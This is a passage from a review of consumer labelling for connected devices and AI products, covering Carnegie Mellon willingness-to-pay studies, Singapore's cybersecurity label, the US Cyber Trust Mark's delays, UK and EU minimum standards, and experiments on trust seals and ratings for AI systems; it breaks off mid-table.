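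Participants would pay about a fifth of a device's price to fix a serious fault. They would pay much less for improvements beyond that, and some of these even lowered what they would pay for the device. Participants thought a device without cloud storage was less risky than one that removed their identity from stored data, but they wanted the cloud features. A grade that gave the most points for the strictest practice would therefore give top marks to some devices that many people do not want. Participants who had defined the terms correctly would pay about $4 more for an improvement than those who had not, so misunderstandings probably reduce a label's value to a careful manufacturer.

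In the second part, 50 other people compared whole labels for a smart speaker, using price lists that went up to $45. Compared with a speaker whose label had every item marked "not disclosed", they would pay about $34 more for one with the most protective label and about $23 less for one with the least protective label. Fifteen of the 50 explained that they would expect a device without information to be much like others on the market.

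A manufacturer with poor practices therefore does better without a label. Unravelling depends on buyers treating a missing label as a bad sign, but these buyers gave unlabelled devices the benefit of the doubt. The researchers conclude that governments should make labels mandatory, although they cite estimates that labelling could cost a manufacturer from $4,000 to $700,000. Their figures also suggest that careful manufacturers would have good reason to join a voluntary scheme. Such a scheme could help shoppers find a good device but leave them knowing little about devices without labels.

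The dollar amounts are unreliable. If the worst label lowered a speaker's value by $23 compared with no label and the best label raised it by $34, the best should be worth about $56 more than the worst, allowing for rounding. When participants compared the two directly, the difference was only $38. The price list stopped at $45, which would explain at least part of the gap. The range of prices offered therefore helped determine the answers, and the researchers had based the first range on the 10% to 30% that people named in the 2019 interviews.

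The sample also skewed the figures upward. The researchers admitted only people interested in buying such devices, and in the second part they kept only those who understood every item on the labels. Even truthful answers from this group are weak evidence of how a shopper who doesn't know what "identifiable" means would respond to the label.

### Other studies of what security is worth

In *Security Update Labels* (2019), Morgner and colleagues proposed and tested a much shorter label, on which manufacturers state the date until which they guarantee security updates and how quickly they will fix a flaw after learning of it, for example "within 30 days". More than 1,400 participants made hypothetical choices between products that differed in these guarantees and in other features. The study used conjoint analysis to estimate from these choices how much weight people give to each feature.

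The end date for updates accounted for 8% to 35% of the influence on people's choices, depending on how risky they considered the type of product. The speed of fixes accounted for another 7% to 25%. This supports the idea that people can use this information when they have something to compare it with, even though "1 month" only worried those who saw it alone.

The percentages cannot be converted into a price premium, and they depend on the options the researchers offered. A choice between no updates and several years of updates will make updates look more important than a choice between four years and five would. But the design has an advantage over the Carnegie Mellon survey, because participants had to weigh security against other features.

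Emami-Naeini and colleagues cite British research by Blythe, Johnson and Manning (2020) and by Johnson and colleagues, in which people said they would pay more for devices with security labels, though no money was at stake. The studies measured the value of the label as a whole, so they could not show which practices people would pay for.

*IoT Marketplace* (Gopavaram, Dev and colleagues, 2021) came closest to the conditions of a real shop. The researchers gave each participant a $25 gift card to spend in an experimental online shop that displayed a privacy rating for every product. Participants chose a fitness tracker and a security camera that they liked, then made a purchase. They were willing to pay for better privacy, but as in Tsai's experiment with batteries, they were spending money that the researchers had given them. The shop also gave only a single rating, so the result does not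 show that people would read through a longer label.

### How much of this would survive in a shop

Participants in the Carnegie Mellon studies had to read the label, had few facts to consider at a time, and compared devices that were otherwise identical. Emami-Naeini and colleagues expected their survey to exaggerate the effect of each fact for these reasons, and suggested that facts with a small effect in the survey might have none in a shop. The questions also changed people's attitudes. Participants were less willing to buy the device in their second scenario than in their first, and less willing still in their third, regardless of the information on the labels.

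The participants' past behavior also suggests caution. In the 2021 survey, 93% of those asked about smart speakers had some concern about the data that speakers collect, yet 54% had a speaker at home. Among those without one who had considered buying it and decided not to, 26% gave privacy or security as a reason, while 44% said that they did not need one and 30% mentioned the price. These are recollections of real decisions made without a label, and they suggest that privacy concerns put off a substantial minority of potential buyers.

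The best comparison for the size of the premium is Tsai's study, in which shoppers made real purchases and paid about 4% more for privacy. The pricing experiment produced a premium of about 20% for a single improvement. Some of the difference may be real, because a connected speaker raises more serious concerns than a pack of batteries. But the French food labels had far larger effects in the laboratory than in supermarkets, so it is risky to base a sales forecast on either figure.

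The order of preferences is more trustworthy than the amounts. In both the survey and the pricing experiment, people strongly disliked devices that shared their data with third parties, lacked access control or received no updates, and they cared less about multi-factor authentication than security specialists might hope. The two studies used different methods and samples, so one badly worded question is unlikely to explain the agreement. Emami-Naeini and colleagues describe the label's effect on real purchases as an open question. A retailer could answer it by showing the label to a random half of its online customers.

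### Why the type of device sometimes matters

The studies have conflicting results on whether people value privacy and security more for some devices than for others. In the 2019 survey, ratings for a camera and a toothbrush differed by about one and a half points on a five-point scale. Morgner's results also varied greatly with the type of product. In the pricing experiment, however, the type of device made no reliable difference, and the estimate for speakers was $1.35 lower than the estimate for smoke detectors.

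Part of the explanation is the choice of devices. A camera films people at home, while few people can imagine what a stranger would do with records from their toothbrush. People who see no danger in a product have no reason to pay for protection from it. In the 2021 survey, 62% of those asked about light bulbs had some concern about data collection, compared with 93% of those asked about speakers. Only 9% of those who decided against a smart bulb gave privacy or security as a reason. Many of those unconcerned about the bulb could not think of any harm its data could do, so a label that explained the harm might change their answers.

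The design of each study also matters. People in the 2019 survey rated all three devices, which encouraged them to compare the devices. Each person in the pricing experiment valued improvements to only one device. All of them had already expressed an interest in both types, which excluded anyone who refused to have a microphone in the house. When these participants explained how much they would pay for better privacy, most did not mention the device. They seem to have put a price on keeping their data from other companies in general. They were more likely to mention the device when discussing security. For instance, those who valued access control for a speaker often pointed out that several people in the household would use it.

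## Government security marks for connected devices

While the Carnegie Mellon researchers were still testing their label, governments began designing their own. Singapore introduced a graded label in 2020, and 870 products had earned it by mid-February 2026. The United States announced a seal called the Cyber Trust Mark in 2023, but as of early December 2026 no product on sale carries it. Both labels mainly cover security, for which standards and laboratory tests already exist. They cover much less of what manufacturers do with the data they collect.

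### Singapore's four levels

Devices in Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme carry one to four asterisks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, the government agency that runs the scheme, started with Wi-Fi routers and smart home hubs because they are widely used and an attack on one can do a lot of harm. It later opened the scheme to all consumer connected devices, including cameras, door locks and printers. The agency's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* describes what is in effect a lemons market, in which manufacturers rush out cheap devices with little security.

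| Level | What it adds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unique default passwords, software updates and a process for dealing with security flaws | The manufacturer declares it, with supporting documents |
| 2 | Secure communications, secure storage of sensitive data and robust authentication | The manufacturer declares it, with supporting documents |
| 3 | Analysis of the device's software for weaknesses | An approved laboratory |
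| 4 | Penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the device | An approved laboratory |

*Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.*

Because the levels are cumulative, the scheme's designers did not have to decide how much a strength in one area should offset a weakness in another, as the designers of Nutri-Score did with fibre and salt. A device with the same default password on every unit fails, however well it does elsewhere. But the upper levels measure how thoroughly somebody has examined a device, not how secure it is. A well-made camera whose manufacturer did not pay for laboratory tests can get no more than two asterisks, the same as a mediocre camera with adequate paperwork. Shoppers could also take two asterisks out of four to mean that a device is only half safe.

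The label is valid only while the manufacturer supports the device with security updates, and for at most three years before the manufacturer has to apply again. The agency publishes separate lists of current and expired products, so shoppers can check whether the label on old stock is still valid, but few are likely to do so.

Singapore's cybersecurity labelling scheme is voluntary except for home routers, which must reach Level 1. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026) announces that these routers will need Level 2 by the end of 2027. The ministry cites a 2025 global operation that found attackers had infected more than 2,700 devices in Singapore, including routers, and added them to a network of hijacked machines. Laboratory tests begin only at Level 3, so unless the levels change,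 the stricter rule will still rely on manufacturers' own declarations.

By March 2026 the agency had received applications for more than 1,000 products. Neither that figure nor the count of 870 labelled products shows what share of devices sold in Singapore have a label, and some of the 870 are routers that shops could not sell without one. The agency told Cybersecurity Magazine that it judges the scheme by the number of labelled products, whether products move to higher levels, and surveys of public awareness. These measures can show that manufacturers take part and that people have heard of the label, but the agency would need sales data like those from the French supermarkets to find out whether the label led anyone to buy a safer device.

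### What a seal is worth in another country

Singapore has agreed with five other countries to recognise each other's security schemes, so that manufacturers do not have to repeat the same tests. For three of these countries, officials had to decide which of Singapore's four levels matched the foreign mark. Their decisions allow comparison of marks that otherwise look alike.

| Partner | Scheme | Treatment in Singapore |
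|---|---|---|
| Finland | Seal, ended on 31 July 2025 | Equivalent to Level 3 |
| Germany | Seal | Equivalent to Level 2 |
| South Korea | Three levels, all with laboratory tests | The middle level is equivalent to Level 3 |
| United Kingdom | Legal minimum, no label | Simpler application for Level 1 |
| Japan | Several levels | Simpler application, since June 2026 |

Shoppers in Finland and Germany both saw a seal showing that a device had passed. But Singapore recognized the Finnish seal at one level higher than the German one, which relies on the manufacturer's own declaration. A seal is easy to understand because it leaves out the details of the standard behind it, but this also prevents buyers from telling whether that standard is strict or lenient.

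Since January 2026, any device with a Singapore label has counted as complying with British product security law, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*. The manufacturer of a device that complies with British law, however, must still apply for even the lowest Singapore rating, one asterisk. Access to the larger British market may give manufacturers a better reason to get the label than demand from Singaporean shoppers. Singapore made a similar arrangement in 2024 with the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry body with its own security label.

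These agreements can also end abruptly. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026) mentions in a footnote that Finland has closed its scheme, the only one of the five to do so.

### The American seal

The Cyber Trust Mark is a shield-shaped logo beside a QR code. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, created it as a voluntary programme in *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). The mark has no levels, and a laboratory will have tested every device that carries it, whereas Singapore tests devices only at Levels 3 and 4.

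A manufacturer first has an accredited laboratory test the product. The 2024 rules let the manufacturer use its own laboratory if that laboratory has the same accreditation. The manufacturer then takes the results to a label administrator, one of several private organisations that decide whether a product may use the mark. A lead administrator recommends the standards and test procedures, runs a publicity campaign and acts as the link between the other administrators and the FCC, which has final authority.

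Grace Burkard of the ioXt Alliance, the mark's current lead administrator, told Collins (2026, *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*) that laboratories will test a device's phone app and cloud services as well as the device itself. Testing the cloud services matters because an attacker who gets into a camera's cloud account does not need to attack the camera. But the rules exclude outside components that the manufacturer does not control. A voice assistant that another company runs could therefore go untested, even though it handles everything people say to a smart speaker.

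The programme also leaves out medical devices, cars and anything without a radio. Consumer Reports (2023), an American product-testing organisation, had urged the FCC to include devices that connect only by cable. A buyer who sees a wired camera without the mark may not know whether it failed the tests, was never tested or was ineligible.

The QR code leads to a public registry where, according to an FCC summary of the plan, buyers would find information such as how long the manufacturer guarantees support and whether security updates are automatic. Langan (2026), in *FCC Commissioner Olivia Trusty to Lead Cyber Trust Mark Launch*, adds privacy disclosures to the list. The mark itself certifies only security, so a camera with strong passwords and prompt updates could qualify for the shield and still send data about its owner to advertisers. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, the sale of data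 worried people more than any other fact on the label, so many buyers may wrongly assume that a device with the shield does not sell their data. The security review badge on Google's app labels carries the same risk.

The FCC provides no money for the program. Under the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), the administrators share the lead administrator's costs, and ioXt accepts the risk of a loss. The administrators will presumably recover their costs from manufacturers, who can choose which administrator to approach. In Edelman's study, the same arrangement let dubious websites shop around for a lenient certifier. Common test procedures and FCC oversight should reduce the risk of lenient certification, but the FCC has not yet settled the procedures.

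Manufacturers worry about lawsuits. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) points out that the FCC refused to protect participants from them. If attackers break into a device with the mark, its owners might sue the manufacturer over what the mark implied. This risk gives manufacturers a reason to keep their claims true, but also to stay out of a voluntary programme.

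### More than three years without a labelled product

The programme has missed both of its early targets. When FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel announced it in July 2023, she hoped to have it running by late 2024, according to *Success of FCC's IoT Cyber Trust Mark Depends Upon Meaningful Standards*, an article by the privacy campaign group EPIC. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FCC Proposes Overly Complex IoT Cybersecurity Labeling Program* reports that the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, warned the FCC that the system was too complex, costly and untested, and that manufacturers might not adopt it. The commissioners unanimously approved the rules in March 2024, and the rules took effect that August.

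In December 2024 the FCC chose UL Solutions, a large testing company, as lead administrator. The White House launched the mark a month later, with support from Amazon, Best Buy, Google and Samsung. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the first labelled products were due by the end of 2025.

The FCC paused the programme in June 2025. Its new chairman, Brendan Carr, was concerned about UL Solutions' ties to China. These included a joint venture with a Chinese firm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators*. Techdirt's *Brendan Carr's Baseless Xenophobia Derails New FCC 'Internet Of Things'* (2025) dismissed the concern. In November 2025, *Consumer tech group anticipates next steps in IoT cyber labeling program* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the FCC was winding down its review. UL Solutions withdrew the next month anyway, and the FCC named ioXt to replace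 it in April 2026.

Whether or not Carr's suspicions were justified, the programme depended on a single private organisation to develop its standards, and nobody else could finish them while the FCC investigated. The delay has also weakened the incentive created by Executive Order 14144, which President Biden signed in January 2025 and which tied federal purchases of consumer connected devices to the mark by 2027. Because the government is a large buyer, this rule could persuade manufacturers to take part even if shoppers ignored the mark, but there are still no marked devices for it to buy.

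Carr put another commissioner, Olivia Trusty, in charge of the rollout in October 2026. The FCC released a new set of proposals on 27 October, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published them on 23 November. The public has until 23 December to comment. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) describes the main ones:

- Manufacturers would have to renew a product's certification every three years and meet any requirements added since the last one.
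- Baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children might face more frequent checks after they go on sale.
- QR codes would lead to an address that the government hosts, with information in English and Spanish.

The FCC is also asking where the label should go, how to deter counterfeits and how to handle complaints. Geller (2026), in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*, quotes another question, what to do about administrators that withdraw or lose their authority. The FCC is clearly asking this because of what happened with UL Solutions.

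A committee of interested parties had recommended renewal every five years, to spare manufacturers the expense. The FCC's security bureau replied that five years "does not adequately align with the fast-paced nature of IoT threat evolution". Suppose a camera earns the mark in January 2028 and its manufacturer stops issuing updates in January 2030. New boxes could carry the mark for another three years if certificates last five years, or for another year if they last three. Because a shorter period reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it, the checks after sale may matter more than the renewal date.

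Trusty hopes that labelled products will reach shops within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*), while Collins reports that the FCC forecasts late 2027. Laboratories cannot start testing until the FCC decides what they should test and how, so another delay would not be surprising.

### What to print on the box

A security label can become outdated, unlike a nutrition table, which stays accurate for as long as the food is on the shelf. A camera can be secure when it leaves the factory and unsafe a month later because somebody has discovered a flaw in its software. Label designers disagree about how to deal with this.

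In *Our Principles for IoT Security Labeling* (2022), Google, which makes cameras and speakers itself, argued for "live" labels, with a printed code that mainly directs people to a website showing the device's current status. If researchers find a serious flaw that the manufacturer cannot fix, the website can change the device's status from safe to unsafe, whereas a printed seal would continue to mark it as safe.

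Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini, three of the researchers behind the Carnegie Mellon label, argue in *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers* (2024) that the most important facts should be on the package. A seal alone makes every device that passes look the same. If one camera will get updates for two years and another for eight, both boxes have the same shield, and only shoppers who scan both codes will learn the difference.

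Few shoppers will probably scan the code, so even an up-to-date live label may inform almost nobody when they choose a product. Few phone users think to look at app labels, and some consumers in the Carnegie Mellon interviews objected to scanning codes in a shop.

Designers can resolve much of the disagreement over what to print on the box and what to put online by sorting facts by how quickly they change. A camera's microphone will still be there after the box is printed, so it can be listed on the box. Printing the end date for updates makes that promise harder to withdraw. A certificate's status can change overnight, and new flaws can be discovered just as suddenly, so this information belongs online. The list of companies that receive the data is harder to place because it changes often and buyers care a great deal about it.

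The FCC's design is closer to Google's, since it puts a seal on the package and shoppers have to scan a code to see the facts. The FCC is asking for comments on the design, so it could still put the end date for updates on the package. Shoppers could then compare marked products without a phone, and Morgner's study suggests they would use the date.

Online shops could show each device's current status from the registry beside its price. People would then see an up-to-date label without scanning anything, at the stage when ratings had the most effect on Egelman's shoppers. People who already own a device have probably thrown away the box. A message from the device's app when its certificate expires or its updates end would reach them, though the manufacturer would have to be willing, or obliged, to send it.

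### How buyers respond to grades and seals

A seal and a grade give manufacturers different incentives. In *The Impact of IoT Security Labelling on Consumer Product Choice and Willingness to Pay*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked people in Britain to make hypothetical choices between devices that differed in price, features and security label. They tested several label designs, including one with grades. Participants were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. With two of the designs, participants would pay as much for security as for better features.

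The exception is a problem for a voluntary graded label, because the manufacturer of a basic device has no reason to apply for a low grade. The Carnegie Mellon pricing experiment suggested the same. Singapore avoids the problem for routers by making Level 1 compulsory. On other devices, a manufacturer that displays one asterisk out of four risks shoppers noticing that the product lacks the other three.

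A seal does not make any product that earns it look bad, but it also gives manufacturers no reason to exceed the minimum standard. For security, though, the expert in the Carnegie Mellon study who preferred a minimum standard to star ratings had a reasonable view. Few shoppers have thought about how much penetration testing a light bulb needs, and a seal lets them choose one without having to decide.

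These hypothetical choices probably exaggerate how much any of the designs would affect sales. In an ordinary shop, only a few products would carry a new mark, and shoppers would first have to learn what it meant.

### Protecting people who never read a label

Labels address a lack of information, but that is not the only reason insecure devices cause harm. When criminals take over a home router and use it to attack a bank, the bank suffers, while the router's owner may notice nothing. Even an owner who understands the label has little reason to pay extra to protect the bank. Economists call such costs to third parties externalities, and the usual remedy is a rule or a tax. It makes sense, then, that Singapore made its label compulsory only for routers.

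Britain considered a compulsory label in 2019 but chose minimum standards instead. Its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to connected devices since April 2024. Manufacturers may not give every unit the same easily guessed default password. They must publish a way to report security flaws and state the minimum period for which they will provide updates. Importers and shops also have duties. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

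The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further and covers software as well as devices. Its main requirements apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must sell products with secure default settings and without known flaws that attackers could exploit. They must normally provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and tell buyers the month and year support ends. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but those that make security cameras, baby monitors or smart locks need an outside assessment unless they follow approved standards.

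| Measure | What it does for a buyer who ignores labels |
|---|---|
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Nothing directly, though manufacturers may improve devices to earn it |
| Singapore's scheme | Basic security on every home router, but no guarantee for other devices |
| British law | No shared default passwords, but no guaranteed length of updates |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure default settings and, for most products, at least five years of updates |

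The British and European rules on updates illustrate the difference between a label and a minimum standard. British law requires manufacturers to publish how long they will provide updates but sets no minimum, so a manufacturer can comply by promising very little. The rule protects only buyers who compare these periods or read a reviewer who has. The European rule gives every buyer five years of updates, and buyers can use the published date to identify manufacturers that offer more.

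Minimum standards can also make a voluntary mark redundant. Finland's label ended on 31 July 2025, and the next day EU security requirements for wireless devices, an earlier and narrower set of rules, became compulsory. Manufacturers gain little from advertising a seal that certifies what the law already requires. A graded label can survive because its upper levels exceed the legal minimum. Singapore has also used its grades to prepare for stricter law, giving router manufacturers years to try Level 2 before deciding to require it.

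Standards can raise the price of the cheapest devices, including for people who would have accepted the risk, and they achieve little if nobody tests imported devices. A legislature also has to pick one rule for everybody. That is easy for default passwords, since hardly anyone wants a camera that strangers can access. It is harder for cloud storage, which some people in the pricing experiment regarded as a risk and others as a reason to buy the device. A label would let the first group avoid the feature without a ban that takes it away from the second.

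## Trust ratings and seals on AI products

Security marks for connected devices rely on tests that laboratories already know how to run. No comparable test exists for whether an AI product deserves trust, but researchers have begun trying out ratings and seals for such products. In most of these experiments, researchers make up both the product and its rating or seal, so the results can show how people react to a label but not whether anyone could award one fairly.

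### Seals for trustworthy AI

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), an early study that combined interviews with a survey, found that seals made people more willing to trust and use AI systems, particularly when the stakes were high. The interviews showed that seals could ease worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about how well the AI performed. By contrast, *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024) found no evidence that seals raise trust.

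*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments since then. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system decided whom to interview. Some saw a seal for trustworthy AI and an explanation of what it meant. One version of the seal also listed seven requirements that a European Commission expert group published in 2019: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. The third experiment added systems that assess university applications or recommend music and television series.

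| Experiment | Participants | Seal | Rise in trust in the system's competence | Rise in intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, found through social media | Plain | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 232, found through social media | Plain | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| 2 | (same experiment) | With the seven requirements | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 846, chosen to resemble the British population | With the seven requirements | 0.79 | 0.64 |

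*Differences from people who saw no seal, in points on seven-point scales, from the results of de Almeida and colleagues.*

Trust ratings rose in every experiment, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The same plain seal on the same hiring system had twice as large an effect in the second experiment as in the first, and the effects were smallest in the experiment with the best sample. The third experiment also found no difference between high and low stakes, whereas Scharowski's survey did find one.

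Listing the seven requirements raised trust further, although both seals represented the same verdict and neither showed how well MyJob had done on any requirement. The scenario is also unusual for a consumer label because job applicants cannot choose the employer's software, so a seal can reassure them without helping them make a choice.

### A traffic light for smart fridges

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) argues that a rating with several levels removes the doubt about what a missing seal means, because even a poor product carries a label. Her experiment tested a horizontal traffic-light label on fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. A filled green, yellow or red circle meant the product met the European expert group's seven requirements to a high, intermediate or low degree.

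The 100 participants were German speakers living in Germany or Austria, 71 of them men. They first read what the products do, what data they collect and what the seven requirements mean. Each person then judged 16 products, 12 with a rating and four without. Every product had its own AI-generated picture and a made-up brand logo, and half had an advertising slogan such as "Listens. Thinks things through." Pfeuffer paired pictures, logos and ratings at random, so products with attractive pictures were no more likely than others to have a green rating.

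After looking at a product for at least four seconds, participants rated how much they trusted it, accepted it and intended to use it. They later saw pairs of ratings without pictures and stated, as a percentage of the price, how much more they would pay for the better-rated product. Finally, they judged the brand logos.

| What participants judged | Scale | Unlabelled fridges | Unlabelled voice assistants | Bayes factor for an effect of the rating |
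|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1 to 5 | 2.54 | 2.41 | 7 × 10²³¹ |
| Acceptance | 1 to 5 | 2.45 | 2.42 | 5 × 10²³³ |
| Intention to use | 1 to 7 | 2.62 | 2.50 | 3 × 10¹⁶⁸ |
| Extra price for a better rating | Percentage | – | – | 3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Opinion of the brand | 1 to 9 | – | – | 0.04 |

*Average ratings are for products without a label or slogan, from Pfeuffer's results.*

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if the rating had an effect as if it had none. Pfeuffer treated values above 3 as conclusive evidence of an effect and values below one third as conclusive evidence against one. The first four results are very strong evidence that better ratings raised trust, acceptance, intention to use and stated value. The value of 0.04 for brands means that those data are 25 times as likely if the rating had no effect as if it had one.

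These numbers measure the strength of the evidence, and a small shift that nearly everybody makes can produce an enormous number. Pfeuffer presents the size of the shifts only in charts, so the results are hard to compare with the roughly $12 that people in the Carnegie Mellon pricing experiment would pay to fix a serious fault. She does report that the premium was smallest for moving from red to yellow, larger for yellow to green, and largest for red to green. In the Carnegie Mellon study, by contrast, people valued fixing a serious fault more than further improvements. The results may differ because a red circle does not identify the fault, so people cannot put a price on avoiding it.

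The design made a strong reaction likely because participants had just learned what the colours meant, knew almost nothing else about the products, and saw all three colours many times. The experiment shows that people can use such a rating, much as shoppers in the French trial could rank foods with Nutri-Score. Like other studies of stated intentions, it cannot predict sales.

Pfeuffer had hoped to learn whether a trust rating protects people from advertising, as some research suggests Nutri-Score does. The study could not answer this because the slogans had no effect on any rating, with or without a label. The result for brands is probably due to each logo being shown only once, since advertising experiments usually need several pairings before opinion of a brand changes.

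People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly, and people who were generally inclined to trust AI, reacted more strongly to the label, trusting products rated green more and products rated red less. Pfeuffer is cautious about this finding, because people who already gave low ratings had little room to go lower. If it is correct, a trust rating would be least useful to the people who find AI hardest to judge.

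### Products without a rating

The most important result for policy is that participants, on average, judged the four unlabelled products about the same as products with a yellow rating. They were fairly sceptical of both. Trust in unlabelled products was around 2.5 out of 5, and intention to use them was around 2.5 out of 7.

Pfeuffer had found the same pattern a year earlier in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025), in which 102 people rated a smart fridge and a voice assistant, each shown as a plain icon. The label had the same three levels but covered only data security and privacy, and it appeared as either a graphic or text. Better ratings increased trust and reduced anxiety about the product, and unlabelled products again matched those with an intermediate rating. The text version produced more trust and less anxiety, but people were willing to pay more for a better rating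 when it was shown as a graphic.

In the earlier study, participants judged the unlabelled products before seeing any labels, and might have given moderate answers because they had no basis for judging them. In 2026 Pfeuffer mixed unlabelled products with labelled ones and found the same pattern.

She calls the tendency a bias, but it was a sensible guess in her experiment. The unlabeled products were chosen at random, so there was no reason to expect them to be worse than average. The same guess would be a mistake in a voluntary scheme, where sellers decide which products carry a label and can leave it off the worse ones.

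Suppose ten companies each make a voice assistant, and a free test would rate three of the assistants green, four yellow and three red. If shoppers treat an unlabelled product as yellow, the green companies gain by displaying their ratings, the yellow ones gain nothing, and the red ones lose customers. Seven products therefore go without a label, and shoppers overrate the three red ones. The yellow companies would have a reason to display their ratings only if shoppers came to trust unlabelled products less than yellow ones.

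Pfeuffer concludes that ratings for AI products should be compulsory. The Carnegie Mellon pricing experiment supports her conclusion, because buyers there also preferred a speaker with no information to one with the worst label. But this preference also weakens her case for ratings over seals. If ratings were voluntary, hardly any product would display yellow or red, so shoppers would see either a green circle or nothing, and a missing circle would leave them as unsure as a missing seal.

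Seals on some AI products might make shoppers suspicious of products without them, and the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues offers some evidence of this. Each participant judged two AI systems in turn. The first had a seal for one group but not for the other, and the second never had one. Seeing a certified system first lowered trust in the competence of the uncertified one from 4.21 to 3.92 on the seven-point scale, and intention to use it from 3.32 to 3.03. These drops were a little under half the size of the gains from having a seal.

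However, the researchers told participants that the second system "has not received a certification label", which no company would print on a box. An online shop could display a similar notice, "not rated", where other products show a rating. This would put some pressure on companies to join the scheme without making it compulsory, but it would also hurt small companies with good products that had not yet been tested.

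### Choosing among good and bad AI systems

In the experiments so far, participants gave opinions, which could not be marked right or wrong. Erlei and colleagues instead set up a market in which 330 people earned money for good choices. Over 30 rounds, participants decided whether a skin mark looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence.

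Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants were not told how many. The pool changed after every round, so participants could not find a good system and keep using it.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy in an outside test. Every good system displayed an accuracy of about 90%, but so did a third of the bad ones. The other bad systems displayed about 65%. A final group of 30 people, in what the researchers call full disclosure, saw both accuracy and the quality of the data used to train each system, which together always identified the good ones.

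Participants knew how often a bad system would display high accuracy, so a perfectly rational person could use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate the chance that a system was good. In the market with six bad systems, all four good systems and two of the bad ones display high accuracy. A system that displays high accuracy is therefore good in four cases out of six, and its chance of answering correctly is two thirds of 90% plus one third of 15%, or 65%.

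| Bad systems out of ten | Any system at random | A system that displays high accuracy | Best policy for somebody who is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | Use AI, with or without accuracy figures |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Use AI only if accuracy figures are available |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | Decide alone |

*Chance of a correct answer, calculated from the settings of the experiment. With full disclosure it is 90%. The 55% is the researchers' assumption about unaided participants.*

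Participants used AI less when more of the systems were bad, but they adjusted far less than the best policy required. They used it in about 60% of rounds when three systems were bad, 48% when six were bad and 33% when nine were bad, even though the bad systems did worse than a coin toss. Thirty rounds of feedback barely improved their estimates of how many systems were bad.

Showing accuracy made no clear difference to how often people used AI, but it changed which systems they chose. Over ten rounds, it raised earnings by 36 coins when three systems were bad and by 24 when six were bad, or roughly one extra correct answer. When nine were bad, the gain was eight coins and could have been due to chance.

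Full disclosure was worth 91 coins over ten rounds in that worst market, or about three extra correct answers. Participants used AI for only 57.7% of decisions, even though they could see which system was right nine times out of ten. By deciding the rest themselves, they gave up 147 coins on average, nearly a fifth of what they would have earned by always using the good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants still distrusted AI, or that they were overconfident or wanted to stay in control, two causes that better information about AI systems cannot fix.

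The researchers conclude that simple disclosure rules that regulators can enforce may work better than exhaustive ones. Their results support the claim that simple disclosure can help, since a single imperfect figure helped people in two of the three markets, but they do not show that less information works better than more. The researchers tested full disclosure only in the market with nine bad systems, where it helped about 11 times as much as disclosing accuracy alone. Full disclosure in that test meant displaying two facts, so the result does not show how people would cope with a long document.

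For a consumer label, how people choose between systems matters more than whether they are reluctant to use any system, since a label has not failed if someone prefers to judge hotel reviews without help. The experiment could not show whether labels would drive bad systems out of the market, because the sellers were simulated and could not change their prices or improve their products.

### Saying only that a product uses AI

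A quality label differs from a statement that a product uses AI, which can by itself put buyers off. In *Adverse Impacts of Revealing the Presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" Technology in Product and Service Descriptions on Purchase Intentions*, Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) found that people were less willing to buy a product when its description mentioned artificial intelligence. They attribute this to lower emotional trust, and the effect was stronger for products that people considered risky.

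A seal could win back some of those buyers. But all of de Almeida's participants knew they were judging an AI system, so the experiments cannot show whether a certified AI product would sell better than one whose maker never mentions AI. A company that can choose whether to mention AI may prefer not to.

A field experiment shows that the effect of mentioning AI also depends on what the AI has produced. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, which Choi, Ghose and colleagues presented at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, describes the experiment, run on an Asian website that sells cars for about $62,000 on average. From November 2024 to August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 152,634 users to see different summaries of customer reviews, or none. Some summaries listed strengths and weaknesses, and others only strengths. They were headed "AI-Generated" or "Human Editor-Generated", or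 gave no source.

| Stated source | Strengths and weaknesses: dealer requests | Strengths and weaknesses: purchases | Strengths only: dealer requests | Strengths only: purchases |
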